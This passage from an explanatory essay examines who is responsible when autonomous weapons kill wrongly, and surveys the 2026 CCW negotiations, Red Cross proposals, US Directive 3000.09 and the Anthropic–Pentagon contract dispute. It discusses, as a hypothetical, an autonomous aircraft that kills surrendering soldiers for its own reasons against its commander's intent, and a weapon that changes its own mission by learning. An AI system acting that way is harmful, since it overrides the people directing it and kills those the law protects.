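Under their tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The aircraft could attack the soldiers in the column if they were fighting, but would have to hold fire if they surrendered. It would not meet the condition if it spared them by luck, for example because ice had covered its camera. The relevant reasons could be those of the commander, a designer, or the lawmakers who protected prisoners.

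The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and its possible effects, and to realise that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. This understanding may come well before the harm. For example, drunk drivers cannot control their cars properly, but they are responsible for a crash because they chose to drink.

Applied to the surrender case, the two conditions give different results depending on the details.

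| What happened | Tracking | Tracing | Who can fairly answer for the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI killed the soldiers for its own reasons, and nobody could have known that it might. | Not met | Not met | Nobody |
| The commander knew that the aircraft ignored surrender and used it to avoid taking prisoners. | Met, because it served the commander's bad reasons | Met | The commander |
| The programmers knew that it ignored surrender but left the matter to the commander, who thought it could recognise surrender. | Not met | Not met | Perhaps nobody |
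| The aircraft nearly always recognised surrender, and the commander knew how often it failed. | Largely met | Met | The commander, for taking the risk |

The commander who wanted no prisoners had meaningful control of the aircraft. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this result because they think control is necessary but not sufficient for using a weapon well.

The most realistic form of the responsibility gap involves an uninformed commander, and it can arise even with a simple machine. The commander feels responsible for the weapon's use but does not understand the weapon, while the programmers who understand it do not feel responsible for how it is used. Something similar happened when test results about Patriot's errors failed to reach the people who trained its crews. Even so, whoever put the weapon into service without telling commanders about its limits was probably negligent,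 so investigators may find someone to blame if they look beyond the programmers and the commander.

*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) supports a rule that commanders must understand their weapons, but such a rule is hard to comply with. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off in time, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators are trained. A busy general may approve the weapon's use without having considered all of this.

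Wood objects that tracking is too demanding a requirement for machines. A thermostat cannot detect that a sick visitor needs a warmer room, but the person who set it still controls it and has forgotten the visitor. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that people can achieve control by arranging a machine's surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot cope with pedestrians may be under control on a road closed to them. By the same reasoning, a weapon that cannot recognise surrender may be under control where nobody could surrender to it.

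### The moral crumple zone

An army could appear to close the gap in responsibility by naming a supervisor and declaring that person responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) warns that the person nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and its designers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

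One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. Once the nose was far too high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning came back. Neither pilot could tell from the controls what the other was doing. French investigators included the system's feedback and the pilots' training among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not on this plane.

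Within days of an Uber test car killing a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said that the company was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving.

The operators in these cases may still deserve some blame. The pilots made a basic mistake, and the backup driver may have been watching a video. Elish also describes a case in which operators escaped blame. The Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses while it indicated to technicians that it had delivered nothing, and the public blamed the software. By the time the press reported those accidents, investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault after months of inquiry. Operators are more likely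 to be blamed unfairly when an accident is public from the start and someone was visibly at the controls.

Suppose the army assigns a supervisor with an abort button to Sparrow's aircraft. The supervisor watches 12 aircraft at once and gets three seconds' notice of each attack, too little time to see on a small screen that the soldiers have put down their weapons. After the bombing, the supervisor is the obvious person to prosecute, although nobody in that job could have saved the soldiers.

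Investigators could fairly blame the supervisor only if they showed that this person could tell the soldiers were surrendering, had time to react, and had both the authority to abort the attack and a working abort button. If any of these was missing, they should ask who designed the job and who decided that one person could watch 12 aircraft. Similarly, when the Patriot crew was found to have followed its rules, attention turned to the people who had written them.

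Supervisors can still deserve some of the blame. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) points out that an operator with full control of a weapon exercises little judgement if they approve every strike by reflex. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could have taken longer or refused, though he would have faced consequences, so he shares responsibility with the commanders who demanded the pace. The supervisor with three seconds had no such choice during the attack. A supervisor who knew beforehand that the job was impossible and told nobody might be to blame for staying silent, but a conscript who complained and was ordered to carry on would not be to blame.

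### Moral blame, criminal guilt and state responsibility

Moral blame, criminal guilt and state responsibility have different requirements, so a killing can fail to meet the requirements for one and still meet those for the others. Moral blame depends on what people knew, what they could control and how much care they took. Several people can share it in different degrees, as when a commander takes a foolish risk with a weapon that an official approved after too few tests.

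Criminal guilt is harder to establish. Courts usually require a guilty mind, which a machine does not have. *Warfare* suggests that the person who chose to use the weapon is a better candidate. A commander who used it to avoid taking prisoners could be guilty of a war crime. A commander who was only careless probably could not be, for the same reason that prosecutions over Minab would be difficult. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but only if a subordinate committed one. Sparrow's gap is therefore most serious in criminal law, where an act that would be a war crime if a pilot committed it may not be a crime when a machine does.

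A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty, because international law treats the conduct of its armed forces as its own. The maker of a civilian product can also be responsible for harm without being to blame. In Simpson and Müller's example, a company sells a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in a few patients, and it may owe them compensation even though it was right to sell the drug. Diego Mauri's chapter "Killer Pays", in the 2024 collection *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, edited by Jan Maarten Schraagen, covers state liability for autonomous weapons.

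Sparrow thinks the families of the dead soldiers are owed more than compensation. A government could also explain why it used the aircraft, name the people who approved its use, and withdraw it from service. But nobody can send a state to prison, and a rich one might treat the payments as a routine expense.

The chain of command does not automatically settle who is responsible. *Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) argues that an autonomous system must fulfil its commander's intent, so that there is a legal link between the commander and the intention of the state that deployed it. Sparrow's aircraft did something its commander never intended, and a government could use that to deny responsibility. To prevent this, states could agree in advance to accept liability for everything their autonomous weapons do, whether or not anyone intended it. Governments that trust their weapons should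 expect this promise to add little to their liability.

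## Proposed rules and the hazard each one addresses

A promise to accept liability would carry more weight if many states made it together. The main forum for rules of this kind is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose expert group has discussed autonomous weapons for a decade. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted "elements of an instrument" by consensus. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) described this as agreement among the convention's 128 parties on how to define lethal autonomous weapons and on the basics of their use. The elements are not binding, and the group sent them to the convention's Review Conference in Geneva that November as material for a later agreement.

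### Which weapons the text covers

Paragraph 25 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A few hours before adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put the group's reading of the definition on record. According to the United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. By that test, Patriot seems to qualify even in semi-automatic mode, because it can fire without its crew's approval.

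The definition appears to leave out weapons sent against a target, or a "specific group of targets", that people have picked. The chair's example of a group was a particular formation that the attackers had identified. The definition would therefore exclude a drone that follows the tank its pilot locked on to, but include one that searches an area for anything resembling a tank. Some cases are harder, such as when an officer spots a column of 12 trucks and sends 12 drones after it, and the column then drives into a town. The officer chose the group, so the drones may not count as autonomous weapons, even though their software now has to tell those trucks from other trucks in the street.

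In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari raises a different concern, that the adopted text may cover too much equipment. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. A missile's launcher met that test, but a weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery did not, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted text requires only that the components operate together. The chair thought the two wordings meant the same thing. Sari doubts it, because in a modern network one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third unit may fire, in combinations that change from attack to attack. Read literally, the text might cover any component that could contribute, and States might then have to review the legality of equipment that nobody regards as a weapon.

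### What the text asks of states

The December 2025 draft of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) would prohibit autonomous weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or cause unnecessary suffering. It would also prohibit any use in which the attacker cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires. These prohibitions largely repeat existing law.

The draft lists ways to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon can make by itself. They should ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission without human involvement, for instance by learning in the field. This requirement would rule out Sparrow's imaginary aircraft. People should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should be able to disable or destroy itself. Before using it, states should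 review its legality, test it realistically, train its operators and commanders, and take steps against automation bias.

Most of these measures are worded with "should". *Box IV* (2026), a statement by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, asked the group to make the reviews, tests and training legal duties. Turkey, by contrast, joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations, that each "must" only reflects an obligation a state already has, and that control does not mean constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

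The September text is weaker than some states wanted. Statements in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting a few days later, indicate some of what was removed. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Panama said the text lacked ethical considerations and some of the guidance on applying human judgement in practice. France's list of missing elements included legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon changing its own mission. The United States also named reviews of modifications as unfinished work. The omission of these reviews matters for drones that gain new functions through software updates, because a state might review only the first version.

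In 2013 Article 36 demanded human control over individual attacks. Italy's delegate later noted that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly". An autonomous weapon by definition attacks without anyone approving the specific target, so states that regulate such weapons without banning them have already given up approval of each target as a general rule.

### Two more rules from the Red Cross

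The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the rest. It considered the July 2026 draft a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty, and valued the draft's ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions.

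One proposed rule would ban autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or that have a target profile representing people. The quoted wording is close to the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the treaty that bans such mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which these weapons would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects the weapons to spread to armed groups, criminals and police forces, which are allowed to use force only as a last resort.

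The other addition would restrict the remaining weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, radars and missiles. These objects stay military, whereas a bus that is a lawful target while carrying troops may be back in civilian use before the weapon arrives. The December draft contained a restriction to "military objects", which the ICRC cites as an earlier version of this rule, but it was gone by July.

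In Ukraine, the first rule would ban drones like those that reportedly hunted soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024. The second would ban a drone that searches for propane tanks, because a petrol station is not military by nature.

### Directive 3000.09

American policy contains many of the same precautions but neither of the Red Cross's bans. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised version, cited by Sari (2026), requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". A weapon must work as intended in realistic tests. It must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. Operators need clear controls and information about the weapon's status.

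Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and before fielding. Supervised systems that protect bases and crewed vehicles from sudden attack are exempt if they target only equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

American officials defend the word "appropriate" by arguing that the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. That is true, but the word leaves the Pentagon to decide whether it has met its own standard. A directive is also easier to change than a treaty, since the department can rewrite it without asking Congress or other countries.

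### The November decision

The Review Conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist reports that states instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding until the draft is finished. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty mandate. The United States and Russia opposed one, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel among the arms producers whose opposition weakened the agreement.

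The United States preferred voluntary norms. Its delegate had argued in September that the group needed more time to work out how existing law applies, that the technology and military practice were changing quickly, and that states would benefit from sharing information about their practices. Russia holds that existing law is sufficient and sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. It adds that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The claim about harm may be right for some weapons, such as drones that follow a target their pilot picked. But if every state defines human control for itself, other states learn very little from its promise to maintain that control.

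Supporters of a treaty doubt that more discussion will help. Austria warned that technology is advancing rapidly and that a patchwork of national interpretations could undermine the law. South Africa thought it would be hard to justify going back after more than a decade of talks. Panama was prepared to cut the group's meetings to five days if the group was only going to repeat itself. Even so, South Africa wanted to keep the talks inside the convention, which includes the major military powers. A treaty written elsewhere could be stricter, but the states with the most advanced weapons could decline to join.

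Support has grown, though the counts measure slightly different things. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and more than 70 did a year later. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

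Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty. The new task goes further than the old one, which was to formulate elements, but a government that wants no treaty can help write the text for two years and then refuse to make it binding.

### Matching measures to hazards

The measures below come from the drafts, the American directive and the campaigners' older demands. Record-keeping most closely matches the July draft's requirement that a weapon's operation be traceable. Testing is difficult because a weapon's components depend on each other, and an error in one can cause errors in others (Conn et al., 2025).

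| Measure | Hazard it reduces | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on target type | Misidentification, and loss of dignity if the limit excludes people | The weapon attacks only things civilians rarely own, such as tanks. | Decoys, and people in or near the target |
| Limit on area | Misidentification | Commanders use the weapon where they know who is present. | Civilians may enter, or the weapon may stray. |
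| Limit on duration | Loss of contact | The situation has less time to change after launch. | A bus can arrive within a minute. |
| Limit on scale | Repeated errors from a hidden flaw, and escalation | The attack pauses until someone has checked the results. | Nobody may check, or the first wave may be large. |
| Ability to intervene | Hidden failure and escalation | A person aborts the attack, or the weapon disables itself. | Jamming, or too little time to notice the error |
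| Testing | Hidden failure | Trials expose faults before anyone uses the weapon. | Rare conditions, software updates and faults between components |
| Training | Misidentification through automation bias | Operators learn when the system tends to be wrong. | Training gives them no extra time or information. |
| Record-keeping | No one responsible | Investigators can see who knew what and who decided. | The harm has happened, and the army may keep the records secret. |
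| Approval of each attack | Misidentification, and killing without moral judgement | A person looks at the target and can refuse. | The person may have only seconds, or see only the software's label. |

Limits on area, search time and target type work much better in combination. Suppose an army launches 500 drones, each drone passes 20 civilian vehicles without finding a real target, and the chance of attacking any one of them is 1%. The drones attack about 91 civilian vehicles. If the army picks an area with a tenth of the traffic and halves the search time, each drone passes one vehicle, and the total falls to five. If the drones also look only for tanks, and this cuts the chance of error to 0.1%, the army can expect one such attack in every two launches. But all these gains depend on the commander's knowledge of the area. If refugees have just moved into it, traffic may not be as light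 as the commander assumed, and the limit on area may protect nobody.

The limit on scale needs careful wording because a cap on attacks per weapon would not limit the use of drones that destroy themselves in their first attack. An army could launch 500 of them without exceeding a cap of one attack each. The December draft refers to the scale of "the operation", which could cover the whole launch if states read it that way.

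### When the software only recommends

As the Gaza case showed, rules on autonomous weapons do not clearly cover software that only recommends targets. On Sari's broad reading, a program such as Maven might count as part of an autonomous weapon if it supplied targets to one, but it would not count if it supplied them to an officer who then ordered a strike.

That boundary gives armies a way to avoid the rules. Suppose a manufacturer replaces a weapon's automatic mode with a button that an operator must press within three seconds to approve an attack. The weapon can no longer attack without human intervention, so the definition probably no longer covers it, and neither do the limits on area, duration and scale. Yet the operator may be no better able to spot a mistake than before. The definition could close this gap by counting an approval as intervention only if the operator has enough time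 and information to refuse.

The December draft's clause on automation bias has a similar weakness, because it covers only weapons that can act without a human decision. People are most likely to defer to a machine when it recommends something and they have to decide. The requirements for testing, training and records would also work well for decision-support software. Limits on area and duration would help less, because the typical failure of such software is a wrong or outdated entry about a person or building.

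### Limits in a contract: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also set limits. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The terms ruled out using Anthropic's model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree.

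Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement the day before the deadline. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but wrote that today's most advanced AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make such systems more reliable. His objection concerns misidentification and hidden failure, whereas someone who believes that letting machines kill people violates human dignity would want the limit to stay however reliable the model became.

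Pentagon officials replied that they did not intend to use the model in weapons without human involvement, and that law and policy already governed such uses. They mainly objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. The government later argued in court that a supplier with such views might disable or alter its model during a war. The objection to a company making these decisions is reasonable on democratic grounds, since voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. It is weaker here because the Pentagon accepted the limit when it signed the contract and was free to buy another model.

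On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the use of its products in defence contracts. The same night, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The wording OpenAI published barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The limit therefore depends largely on rules such as Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve each attack.

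Anthropic sued in March. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case. Neither ruling decided how far a supplier may restrict military use.

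The dispute shows how narrow a contractual limit can be. In the war against Iran, which began the day after Trump's order, the military used Claude inside Maven. People still approved the strikes, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons did not cover that use. A supplier can act without waiting for 128 states, but its limit covers only its own product, and the customer can turn to a competitor.

### Speed against an enemy without limits

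The most serious military objection to requiring human approval is that a force that waits for it will lose to one that does not. Suppose 40 drones approach a ship within two minutes, and four operators need 15 seconds to check each one. The operators can check only 32 in that time, so the other eight get through.

An incoming drone is military by nature and has nobody aboard, so even the Red Cross's proposals would let a ship's guns fire at it automatically. The captain would still have to keep friendly aircraft away, because a crew can misidentify them, as the crew of USS Gettysburg did when it mistook two jets for missiles. Limits on target, area and duration also cause little delay once a weapon is in flight, because the commander sets them before launch.

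The objection is stronger for attacks on infantry protected by jamming. An army that obeyed the Red Cross's ban would have to attack them another way, while its enemy might not. Nobody has published figures that show how large this disadvantage is. Ukraine has more reason than most countries to want every advantage, but it has so far kept its rule on human verification. A treaty could reduce the disadvantage against states that complied because their opponents did, but the disadvantage would remain against states that refused to join or cheated.

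### Can anyone check?

Inspectors cannot see from the outside whether a drone follows targets or selects them, which makes this harder to verify than the number of missiles a state has. A state could also show inspectors one version of the software and install another the next day. Governments are unlikely to open their code to inspection, and Turkey stated in September that nothing in the text should require states to share it.

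Checking how armies use these weapons is more practical than checking what they own. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned a great deal from drones that failed to explode. Suppose they have a 2% chance of recovering readable software from any one drone. After *n* forbidden attacks, the chance that they have recovered at least one example is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is about 18% after ten attacks and 87% after 100. A state could hide an occasional violation but would struggle to hide a habit. Encryption would lower these odds, and a state can deny evidence that its enemy collected.

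Many rules of war have no system of verification, including the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, which the parties to this same convention adopted in 1995. Such rules still affect what law-abiding armies buy and teach, and give prosecutors and allies a standard to apply. They offer much less protection against a government that has decided to cheat, so a state that fears a surprise attack may reasonably want more than a promise to comply.

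### A vague standard

The expert group's debates support the complaint that "control" is too vague. In September 2025 delegates were still arguing about what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant, as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) records. In a statement a year later, Turkey accepted the words but read them as adding nothing.

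Some flexibility is necessary because weapons and settings differ, but a general standard is a problem when it has no specific duties attached. Consensus makes this more likely, because delegations can often agree on a principle more easily than on its details. The drafters could keep the standard flexible and still require every launch order to state the permitted targets, the area, the time limit and the maximum number of attacks, and to name the person who set them. Governments would still disagree about how large the numbers should be, but an investigator could check whether a commander had set limits and whether the weapon had stayed within them.
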